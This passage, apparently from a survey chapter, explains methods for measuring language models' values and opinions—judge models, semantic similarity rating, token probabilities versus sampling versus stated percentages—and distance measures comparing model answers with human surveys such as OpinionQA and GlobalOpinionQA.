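A language model can rate how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, but the rating depends on the model and on the wording of the instructions. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values and had several models rate them from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). The sign of the rating differed between models for 48% of the texts. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, and rewording the instructions moved a rating by 3.6 points.

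The models agreed much better about which of two texts supported a value more, so VALUEFLOW builds its scores from comparisons. For each value, language models compare texts from a library of 10,000, mostly two at a time. A statistical model called Plackett–Luce then gives every text a strength θ that best explains the results. For two texts a and b it assumes that

P(a ranks above b) = exp(θ_a) / (exp(θ_a) + exp(θ_b))

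The researchers convert these strengths to a scale from −10 to +10. To score a new reply, a judge ranks it three times among five library texts spread along the scale. The software holds the library texts' strengths fixed and finds the strength for the reply that makes the three rankings most probable. A reply that always ranks above a text at +3 and below one at +7 gets a score between the two.

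Ranking reduced the share of sign flips to 29% and the average gap between models to 2.8 points. Ranking produces less extreme numbers, which alone could have narrowed the gap, but the scores also had the same sign as human labels more often (86.8% of the time, up from 82.5%). In a separate study with 25 people, the library scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Ranking is therefore the better method, but a single score is still unreliable because the direction remains in dispute for almost three in ten texts.

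Kim and colleagues also point out that each value has its own scale, so a text that scores +6 for both security and power doesn't necessarily support them equally. VALUEFLOW can show that one model's replies support security more than another's, but its scores alone can't establish whether a model puts security ahead of power, which a value profile is supposed to show.

### From a reply to a distribution

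All of these methods reduce a reply to one number per value, even when readers could reasonably disagree about it. Someone who writes "I'd probably buy it" might mean a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) keeps this ambiguity by turning each reply into a distribution over the scale.

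Their method, semantic similarity rating, requires a reference sentence for every point on the scale. An embedding model converts the reply and the reference sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If γ_r is the similarity between the reply and the sentence for point r, and γ_min is the lowest of these similarities, the probability of r is

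p(r) = (γ_r − γ_min) / Σ_k (γ_k − γ_min)

The full formula allows a small extra term so that the least similar point doesn't have to get exactly zero. Suppose the similarities for points 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.49. Subtracting 0.30 from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.19, which add up to 0.60. The probabilities are then about 0, 7, 20, 42 and 32%, and the average rating is 3.98. This distribution describes how one text could be read, not how much the model's replies vary between runs.

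Maier and colleagues tested the method on purchase intent, not on values. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans said how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. GPT-4o answered the same question in the role of people with the same age, income and other characteristics. They compared three ways of getting a rating from the model.

| Method | Similarity to human distribution | Correlation attained |
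| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o gives a number directly | 0.26 | About 80% |
| GPT-4o writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o writes a reply, then semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

The similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 means they are identical. The last column measures how closely the model and the humans agreed on which products they favoured. It is the correlation between their average ratings, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, which is about the highest correlation any method could achieve.

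When GPT-4o gave numbers directly, it usually answered 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. Its written replies contained more information than those numbers. But the researchers had adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on other surveys. Scores can also have a realistic distribution but distinguish poorly between products. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash no personal characteristics, the similarity between distributions reached 0.91, but the model attained only 50% of the possible correlation because it rated most products favourably.

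*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested semantic similarity rating on 69 cases from eight domains. The method gave exactly the right point on the scale in 65–77% of cases, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o as judges. In a larger experiment, the judges' ratings had about a quarter of the variance of the semantic similarity ratings. The paper interprets the judges' lower variance as false precision, but some of the method's extra variance is probably error, since it was also less accurate. Neither study tested whether embeddings reliably separate texts that support a value from texts that oppose it, which would be necessary before using the method to measure values.

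### How well judges agree with people

For ValueBench, Ren and colleagues took 100 pairs of replies to the same question and had a master's student in sociology say which reply leaned further towards yes. The student agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's ratings on 80% of the pairs. Guessing would have produced about 50%, and with only 100 pairs the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. The researchers had left out pairs that GPT-4 Turbo rated the same, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 Turbo had missed differences between those replies. The test also checked only which reply in each pair was rated higher, so a judge that rated every reply two points too high could still have passed.

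Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ran a larger check on a harder task. Fifty-one people each read ten pieces of advice written by a model and rated, from 1 to 6, how much each piece emphasized each of six values. GPT-4o-mini rated the same combinations, giving 3,060 pairs of ratings. The correlation was 0.48, so GPT-4o-mini's ratings accounted for about 23% of the variance in the human ones. Half of the ratings concerned values that a classifier had marked as irrelevant to the situation, so GPT-4o-mini could have achieved some of that correlation just by telling relevant values from irrelevant ones. But individual people's ratings are noisy, and GPT-4o-mini would probably agree better with an average over several readers.

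A judge can hardly be expected to match people much better than they match one another. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study of value recognition, pairs of annotators chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed 62.4% of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With ten values to choose from, chance agreement was about 10%, which gives a kappa of 0.58. People agree more on simpler questions. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether a value was present, and 0.81 when they also marked whether the text endorsed it, discouraged it or discussed it neutrally. The judge model's agreement with human annotators was lower, at about 0.62.

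Some studies nevertheless find that judges are more accurate than individual humans. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 posts that at least four people had each labelled for Schwartz's values. The model's typical error was 1.45 against the average human label, compared with 1.74 for a single annotator against the other annotators. Large errors count disproportionately in this measure, which favors a judge that avoids them by staying near the middle of the scale. The result supports using a judge in place of one annotator, but it doesn't show that the judge detects differences between texts.

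A judge's random errors will largely cancel out over thousands of replies, but its systematic errors will not. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, to look for Schwartz's ten values in the same set of morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini found none in 4.8%. For morals written by a model, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%. Both judges therefore found at least one value more often in the model's morals than in people's, but the estimate of how often people express values depended heavily on the judge.

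### Five scorers on the same answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of scorers in *STONIC*, a larger project that also compares models' writing with their ratings and choices. They collected short free answers to 5,144 situations from 35 model configurations and scored the same answers in five ways. Two of the scorers start from the perceptions that GPV extracts, one passing them to ValueLlama and the other to DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to detect values in arguments. Two more apply DeBERTa directly, either to each sentence or to the whole answer. The fifth, FULCRA, predicts a full set of value scores from the whole answer.

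| Scorer | Records | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Highest-scoring values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPV and ValueLlama | Direction | 53.1% | 26.4% | Benevolence, security, conformity |
| GPV and DeBERTa | Presence | 96.3% | 0.3% | Universalism, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa, by sentence | Presence | 97.1% | 1.1% | Security, conformity, benevolence |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | Presence | 97.1% | 12.6% | Security, conformity, benevolence |
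| FULCRA | Direction | 97.1% | 95.7% | Benevolence, security, self-direction |

Universalism ranked first when DeBERTa scored the extracted perceptions but second to last when ValueLlama scored them. When DeBERTa scored individual answers sentence by sentence, its top value matched ValueLlama's only 31% of the time.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the scorers record different things. An answer that warns against seeking power should score high on presence and negative on direction. ValueLlama detected self-direction in 28% of answers, with an average direction of only +0.30 when present. It detected universalism in only 4.5%, but those answers almost always supported it, with an average direction of +0.96. Over all answers, self-direction scored +0.09 and universalism +0.04.

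Other disagreements are errors. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers in which ValueLlama found no value and DeBERTa found a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit statement of a value. They chose these answers because the models disagreed, so the result doesn't give an error rate, but it does show that a text can express values even when ValueLlama scores it zero.

Human labels did not settle which scorer to use. Three annotators labelled 200 of the answers, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.42 for presence). One test measured how often a scorer gave a higher score to a value the annotators considered present than to one they considered absent. Guessing would give 50%. FULCRA scored 89%, though only 91 of the answers had FULCRA scores. DeBERTa with GPV scored 78% and ValueLlama 59%, but ValueLlama was trained for relevance and direction, not for presence in general.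 However, FULCRA finds several values in almost every answer, and its top two scores typically differ by only 0.00024, so it is a poor guide to which value ranks first.

A value score taken from free text depends on the model, the prompts and the scorer. Comparisons between models are safest when the same scorer has rated them on the same prompts. A claim that one value ranks first for a model needs support from a second scorer of a different kind. A score near zero also needs checking, because it can mean either that the value was absent or that support and opposition cancelled out.

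This also affects the finding by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues that benevolence scored higher in dilemmas than on the questionnaire, because a judge model scored the dilemma responses but not the questionnaire answers. The models may well favour benevolence more in concrete conflicts, but a judge that tends to score any considerate reply as benevolent would produce the same uniform shift. Scoring the same responses with a second judge of a different kind would help separate the two explanations.

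## Obtaining an answer distribution from a model

Survey questions with fixed answer options need no judge model, because every valid answer is one of the options. But the researcher does need an answer distribution. A single model is not a sample of many respondents, so each option's share has to come from the model's token probabilities, from repeated answers, or from percentages that the model writes down.

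### Four methods

The most common method uses the token probabilities of the option labels. The prompt lists the options as A to D and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher then looks up the score z that the model gives each letter as its next token, and applies the earlier formula for token probabilities to the letters alone:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where j runs over the option labels

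Some probability usually goes to tokens other than the answer letters. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 48, 24, 6.4 and 1.6%, the other 20% goes to replies that start differently, such as with "As" or "I". Dividing by the 80% on the letters gives 60, 30, 8 and 2%, the invented distribution from the beginning. But the result would be the same if the letters had only 8% between them, in the same proportions, and the model nearly always began with a refusal. The researcher also has to choose the right token, since many vocabularies contain both "A" and "A" with a space in front. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that switching between the two can change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

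A related method scores the whole answer, such as "A. Very big problem". If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, its perplexity is

PPL = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(−1/n)

Likely text has a low perplexity, so the researcher inverts the perplexity of each option and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p(i) = PPL_i^(−1) / Σ_j PPL_j^(−1)

The exponent 1/n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens, but it also flattens the distribution. For example, two options' letters might have probabilities of 90% and 10%, each followed by three tokens that are almost certain because the model only has to copy the option's text. The inverse perplexities are then the fourth roots of these probabilities, about 0.97 and 0.56, which rescale to 63% and 37%.

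Repeated sampling treats the model more like a population. The researcher asks the question N times and counts the n_i replies that choose option i:

p(i) = n_i / N

Small samples often miss rare answers. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the rarer one to about 4.2%. The probability that five samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.042)^5 ≈ 0.81

Shen and colleagues warn about this 81% because some studies use exactly those settings. At a temperature of 1, five samples would miss the option 59% of the time. Drawing more samples reduces the noise but doesn't undo the effect of the temperature, so the option would still make up about 4% of even a thousand samples drawn at 0.7.

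The last method is to ask the model directly for the distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models return a line of text such as {A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%}. This method needs no formula, but the prompt has to make clear whose answers the percentages describe.

| Method | What the researcher needs |
| --- | --- |
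| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Inverse perplexity | The model's probabilities for every token of an answer that the researcher supplies |
| Repeated sampling | Only the replies |
| Stated percentages | Only the replies |

Token probabilities and inverse perplexity therefore require some access to a model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but companies with closed models provide little or none. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) could read GPT-4o's 20 most likely next tokens, which is usually enough for the option letters but not for scoring whole answers.

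### Three methods on the same questions

Shen and colleagues compared token probabilities, inverse perplexity and repeated sampling on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used ten open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1.

They then changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. One version gave a plain instruction, another added the opening words of the reply ("Certainly! I would select option"), and a third included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels, so that "Very important" became D instead of A, or replaced the letters with other labels such as 0 to 3. For each change, they recorded how often the top answer switched and used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far the distribution moved.

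None of the methods was stable. With token probabilities, changing the prompt style changed the top answer on 60% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for Qwen2.5 7B. The rates were lower for the largest models, at 22% for Llama 3.1 70B and 14% for Qwen2.5 72B. Models sensitive to prompt style tended to be sensitive to labels too. Inverse perplexity was the most stable method overall, and its distributions changed least in every model when the prompt style changed. Neither token probabilities nor sampling was consistently more stable across prompt styles, but sampling was less sensitive to labels in the Llama and Qwen families.

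Part of this advantage probably comes from the formula itself. Suppose a new prompt moves the letter probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. The token method shows a shift of 30 points. For the same change, inverse perplexity with the four-token answers described above moves only from 63% to 53%. Sampling, in contrast, can make answers look less stable than they are. For an option at 50%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 16 points, so two sets of samples would often differ even if the prompt stayed the same.

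Shen and colleagues explain that stability is not enough, because a method that gave every option the same probability, whatever the question, would be perfectly robust but provide no information about the model.

One of their results comes close to this. They corrected the token method for each model's bias toward certain labels, which they estimated by rotating the options through every position. For Falcon 7B, the average distance between prompt styles fell from 0.310 to 0.037. The answers were almost perfectly stable by that measure, but the top answer still switched on 40% of questions. The corrected distributions were presumably so flat that a small shift could put a different option first.

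A useful method should therefore also respond to relevant information. To test this, Shen and colleagues named one of six countries in the prompt (the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico or Egypt) and checked whether the answers moved towards that country's survey results. The answers did move this way with all three methods in almost every model, and token probabilities usually moved the most. Sampled answers moved less in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

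The researchers conclude that sampled text misses a real change in the model, but the text is what a user receives. If a model always began its reply with a letter, sampling at a temperature of 1 would estimate the same distribution as the token probabilities, apart from noise. A large gap therefore suggests that many replies begin some other way, in which case the letter probabilities describe answers the model seldom gives.

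They also tested whether the survey answers predicted how models rate actions. For each survey question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote everyday scenarios, each with two actions that reflected opposite answers. In one scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. Each model rated the two actions separately. The researchers correlated these ratings with the probability the model had assigned to the matching end of the survey scale.

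Most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, so the survey answers typically accounted for 4 to 16% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one. Correcting for label preferences raised the correlations slightly, for example from 0.35 to 0.40 for Qwen2.5 72B's token probabilities.

The scenarios may partly explain the weak correlation, since a person who cares deeply about family could still prefer assisted living. Without human results on the same scenarios, it is hard to know how high a correlation to expect. The ratings are also stated preferences, so even a strong correlation would not show that survey answers predict what a model does.

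### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Stated percentages usually match human surveys best, but Shen and colleagues did not test them. Meister and colleagues asked five models to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to other options to make the model's distribution match the group's (the total variation distance). GPT-4's stated percentages had an average error of 0.229, against 0.550 for its token probabilities. The token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have produced an error of 0.363.

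Models also fail when the prompt contains the correct distribution, so lack of knowledge about the groups can't be the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It gave the first answer in all 200 separate calls, but returned 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. For some of their prompts, the gap between the top two scores was so large that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting was 2.

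The same thing happened with real survey questions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions in the roles of 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages directly. Using the profiles of actual Pew respondents made no significant difference. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of profile-question pairs produced the same answer every time, whereas real people who share a profile often disagree.

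Much of the gap appears to come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In the OLMo 2 family, Jang and colleagues found that the average sampling error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. The models either stated the percentages or replied in their own words as individual interviewees, and a judge model matched each reply to an answer option. These are the average errors:

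| Model | Stated percentages | Individual replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |

The base models did almost as well with individual replies as with stated percentages, and the smallest base model did better with individual replies. The finding that models describe opinions better than they reproduce them therefore applies mainly to post-trained models. Base models are not especially good at reproducing opinions either, since an even split across the options would have had an error of 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave only stated percentages, had the lowest error, 0.142.

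Newer models still have this gap. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on effects known from experiments with people. All eight scored higher at predicting an effect than at reproducing it with simulated participants. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that on games, surveys and personality tests, the standard deviation of leading general-purpose models' answers was only 53 to 70% of the human figure. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%. Some narrowing is expected on the tasks that ask for a best guess about one person, because good guesses stay near the average.

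Further training can reduce the problem. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then trained it for one to three GPU-hours, rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalising those it produced too often. The probability of heads fell to 4.1%, and the model also became better at sampling from opinion distributions given in the prompt. Such training makes a model better at simulating whatever population the prompt describes, but it does not make the model's own orientation easier to measure.

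### Knowing opinions and having them

Stated percentages are the best of the four methods for estimating what Americans think, but that does not make them the best measure of a model's value orientation. A political scientist can correctly estimate that 52% of Americans call the gap between rich and poor a very big problem without revealing what she thinks of the gap herself.

These studies prompt models for the same kind of knowledge. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told models to base the percentages on "your understanding of how humans may respond". Meister and colleagues also gave the task to people, who guessed how various groups would answer rather than giving their own opinions. Their guesses had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4.

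A model's stated percentages can also favour a different answer from the one it would give. When Liu and colleagues had three models simulate people from particular countries, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions. With no country in the prompt, the figure ranged from 32% to 44%, depending on the model. A model can therefore appear to agree with a population because its stated percentages favour answers it would not choose.

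Stated percentages can even match a country's answers just because they are spread fairly evenly across the options. With no country in the prompt, the percentages from OLMo 3.1 32B matched Mongolia's answers second best out of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly, and the model's percentages were also flatter than most human distributions. The method in the thought experiment, which always returns equal probabilities, would match Mongolia well for the same reason.

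Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the stated percentages and the token probabilities, with weights that favour the top answer from the token probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the error against human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The average is a reasonable compromise for simulating people, but it is harder to interpret as a measurement because it is neither an estimate of the population's answers nor a measure of how often the model gives each answer.

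Some evidence suggests that a model's own position can affect its estimates of other people. Psychologists call the human version of this the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four older models the role of a college student and assigned them a choice, such as writing a term paper alone or in a group. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would write alone when the prompt said it had chosen to write alone, and 40% when the prompt said it had chosen the group. Each model showed this kind of effect in three of the four stories. The experiment suggests that the percentages a model gives don't reflect only its knowledge of people. It doesn't show that a model's unprompted leanings have the same influence, because the researchers assigned the choices.

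Token probabilities and sampled answers are closer to a model's own orientation, as long as the prompt does not assign a role. A narrow distribution may then reflect a settled view rather than a mistake. But models also repeat themselves when there is nothing to have a view about. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. If a model calls inequality a very big problem in 85% of its replies, that frequency may likewise reflect post-training more than the strength of any conviction. The most frequent answer is better evidence of the model's orientation than the exact frequency.

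*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) draws a similar distinction. When the researchers repeatedly asked Llama 3.3 70B for a single travel destination, its answers were concentrated on very few places, but when it stated a distribution instead, that one answer covered 34 or 35 places. They interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about the probabilities.

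To avoid these problems, one could ask a model how often it would choose each option if it answered the question a hundred times. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives reason to doubt the replies. The study used models' statements about themselves to predict a given model's behavior. That model's own statements scored 0.24, while other models' statements about themselves scored 0.35. Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. A model's percentages for itself would therefore probably reflect knowledge of a population again, in this case AI assistants in general.

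## Comparing a model's answers with a human sample

After obtaining answer distributions from a model and a survey, researchers express the gap between them as a number. They use several formulas for this, and the choice of formula can change which of two models appears closer to the public.

### Four measures of the gap

Let h(i) be the share of the human sample that chose option i, and m(i) the share of the model's probability on that option. The simplest measure compares averages. If μ_h(q) and μ_m(q) are the average human and model answers to question q, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference over Q questions is

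MSD = (1/Q) Σ_q (μ_m(q) − μ_h(q))²

Because of the squaring, one large gap counts for more than several small ones.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence works option by option. It measures how poorly the model's probabilities predict the answers people gave:

KL(h‖m) = Σ_i h(i) · log₂(h(i) / m(i))

It is zero if the two distributions match, and infinite if the model gives no probability at all to an answer that somebody chose. It also changes when h and m swap places. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, a(i) = (h(i) + m(i)) / 2:

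JS(h, m) = √(½ KL(h‖a) + ½ KL(m‖a))

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model and the humans have no answer in common. Some papers instead report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, so a distance of 0.42 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.18.

Neither KL nor JS uses the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" get the same score. The Wasserstein distance does use the order. It is the least total movement, counted as probability times steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. If H(k) and M(k) are the shares of humans and of the model's probability on options 1 to k, then for N options

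W(h, m) = Σ |H(k) − M(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

### A divided public and three models

Suppose that 40% of people answer 1 on a five-point question, 10% answer 2, nobody answers 3, 10% answer 4 and 40% answer 5. Model A always answers 3. Model B gives each answer with a probability of 20%. Model C, like people, mostly answers 1 or 5, but it answers 1 more often. Its probabilities for answers 1 to 5 are 60%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 20%.

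The cumulative human shares at options 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and model B's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The gaps of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.6. The other results are calculated the same way.

| | Model A (always 3) | Model B (random) | Model C (leans to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer (humans: 3) | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Squared difference of averages | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
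| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Infinite | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average answers of A and B match the human average exactly, and C's is the furthest from it. But A always gives the same answer, the only one that no human gave. An average of 3 can come from a public that is evenly divided or from one that has no strong views, and the mean squared difference is the same in both cases.

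The other two distances rank B and C differently. C is closest by the Jensen-Shannon distance because it puts its probability on the options people chose. Random answering is closest by the Wasserstein distance because an even spread is never far from any distribution, while C needs 20% of its probability moved across the whole scale. Both rankings are valid. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales, but it favors models that spread their answers, so a researcher who uses it should also report the score for random answering.

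Except for the average, none of the measures in the table shows which way a model leans. The mirror image of C, with 20, 10, 0, 10 and 60%, favours the opposite side but gets the same score as C on all the other measures. If 1 stood for more equal incomes and 5 for greater incentives, C and its mirror image would have opposite priorities but be equally close to the public. A distance of zero would not reveal a priority either, because the model's answers would then be as divided as the public's. To learn which value a model favours, a researcher has to look at the answers themselves and needs a theory that links them to values.

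All four measures also take one question at a time, so they ignore how one person's answers to different questions hang together.

### American opinion as the standard

The method became established in 2023 through two datasets. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew surveys, on subjects from guns to automation. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, took the token probabilities of the answer letters, and compared these with the answers of American adults and of 60 demographic groups. Their score, which they call alignment, turns the Wasserstein distance into a similarity:

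Alignment = (1/Q) Σ_q [1 − W(h_q, m_q) / (N_q − 1)]

Dividing by N − 1, the greatest possible distance between two answers on the scale, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers excluded refusals because "refused" has no place on an ordered scale. They placed a final option such as "neither" at the middle of the scale.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own. On the question about rich and poor, a model that answered at random would have an alignment of 0.75 with the Americans in YouGov's poll. The invented model from the beginning, with 60, 30, 8 and 2%, would get 0.93. In the worked example above, A, B and C would get 0.55, 0.85 and 0.80. Most of the range from 0 to 1 therefore goes unused, and a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

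Santurkar and colleagues solved this by computing the same score between groups of people. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

The second comparison slightly favours the human groups, because each of them is part of the public. Women make up about half of the public, so their distance from it is about half their distance from men. But this overlap makes little difference for a small group such as Mormons, and the small groups are also closer to the public than the models are, so the finding still holds.

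It is less clear that a model should be compared with a group rather than with an individual. A group's answers are spread over several options, but one person gives only one answer, so in the worked example any single person would have an alignment of 0.50 to 0.55 with the public, no better than model A. A model that always gives the same answer is unrepresentative if we treat it as a population, but about as representative as anyone else if we treat it as an individual.

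The best-known result from Santurkar and colleagues' study is that training on human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative. The base model davinci had an alignment of 0.792 with political moderates, compared with 0.705 for the feedback-trained text-davinci-003. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which lowers the score whenever the public is divided, whichever option the model chooses. To check this effect, the researchers sharpened each group's distribution towards its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, giving these groups' typical answers but not reflecting the members who disagreed.

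Some of the change was nevertheless a shift in which groups the models matched best. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals (0.721) better than very conservative people (0.661), whereas davinci matched both about equally well (0.774 and 0.772). The answers of feedback-trained OpenAI models also shifted towards those of people with more education and higher incomes. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group raised its score only modestly and left the ranking of groups mostly unchanged.

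The study's highest scores are also suspect. Among the nine models, the small base model ada was the best match for very conservative people (0.811), very liberal people (0.791) and the three ideological groups in between. No set of opinions could match all five groups best. More likely, ada scored highest because it spread its probability fairly evenly across the answers, as model B does.

### The nearest country may still be far away

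In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and defined its similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. This measure works for questions whose options have no order, such as whether a government should permit or prevent certain kinds of speech.

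The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

A model's answers can be more similar to those of the United States than to any other country's and still be far from them. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else is counted as choosing democracy, the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.45 between the model and Americans, 0.78 between the model and Russians, and 0.37 between Americans and Russians. The model is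 therefore nearer to Americans than to Russians, but further from Americans than Russians are. A ranking of countries by their similarity to the model doesn't show this unless the distance between the human samples is also reported.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also shift its answers too far. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. With the Russian prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. The prompt moved the model's answers toward a stereotype and past the actual Russian distribution.

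### Survey weights and sampling error

The human side of the comparison is itself an estimate. Pollsters who weight a sample to match the population give each respondent a weight w. The share of option i is then

h(i) = (sum of the weights of people who chose i) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose that graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of the population, and that 60% of graduates and 40% of other people agree with a statement. The raw share who agree is 50%, but weighting the sample to match the population lowers it to 47%. A model that agrees 50% of the time would be three points too high for the population, even though it matched the raw sample. Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's weights, whereas Durmus and colleagues computed each country's shares from raw counts.

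Weights come at a price, because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the sample is only as informative as 800 people with equal weights.

Sampling error tends to make two similar distributions look further apart, because a distance can't be negative. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question, two random samples of 1,200 people would differ by about 1.6 percentage points on average, and two samples of 100 people by almost 6. A group with few respondents can therefore look further from a model than a large group with the same views. Comparing random halves of the same group shows how much distance chance alone produces.

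A large survey reduces the uncertainty from sampling people, but not the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers, which can be much larger. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a European study, had 50,116 human respondents. Resampling them gave a 95% interval of 0.581 to 0.582 for GPT-5.5's overall alignment. Also resampling the model's 20 answers to each question gave an interval of 0.569 to 0.591, about twenty times as wide.

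### Religion in Asia

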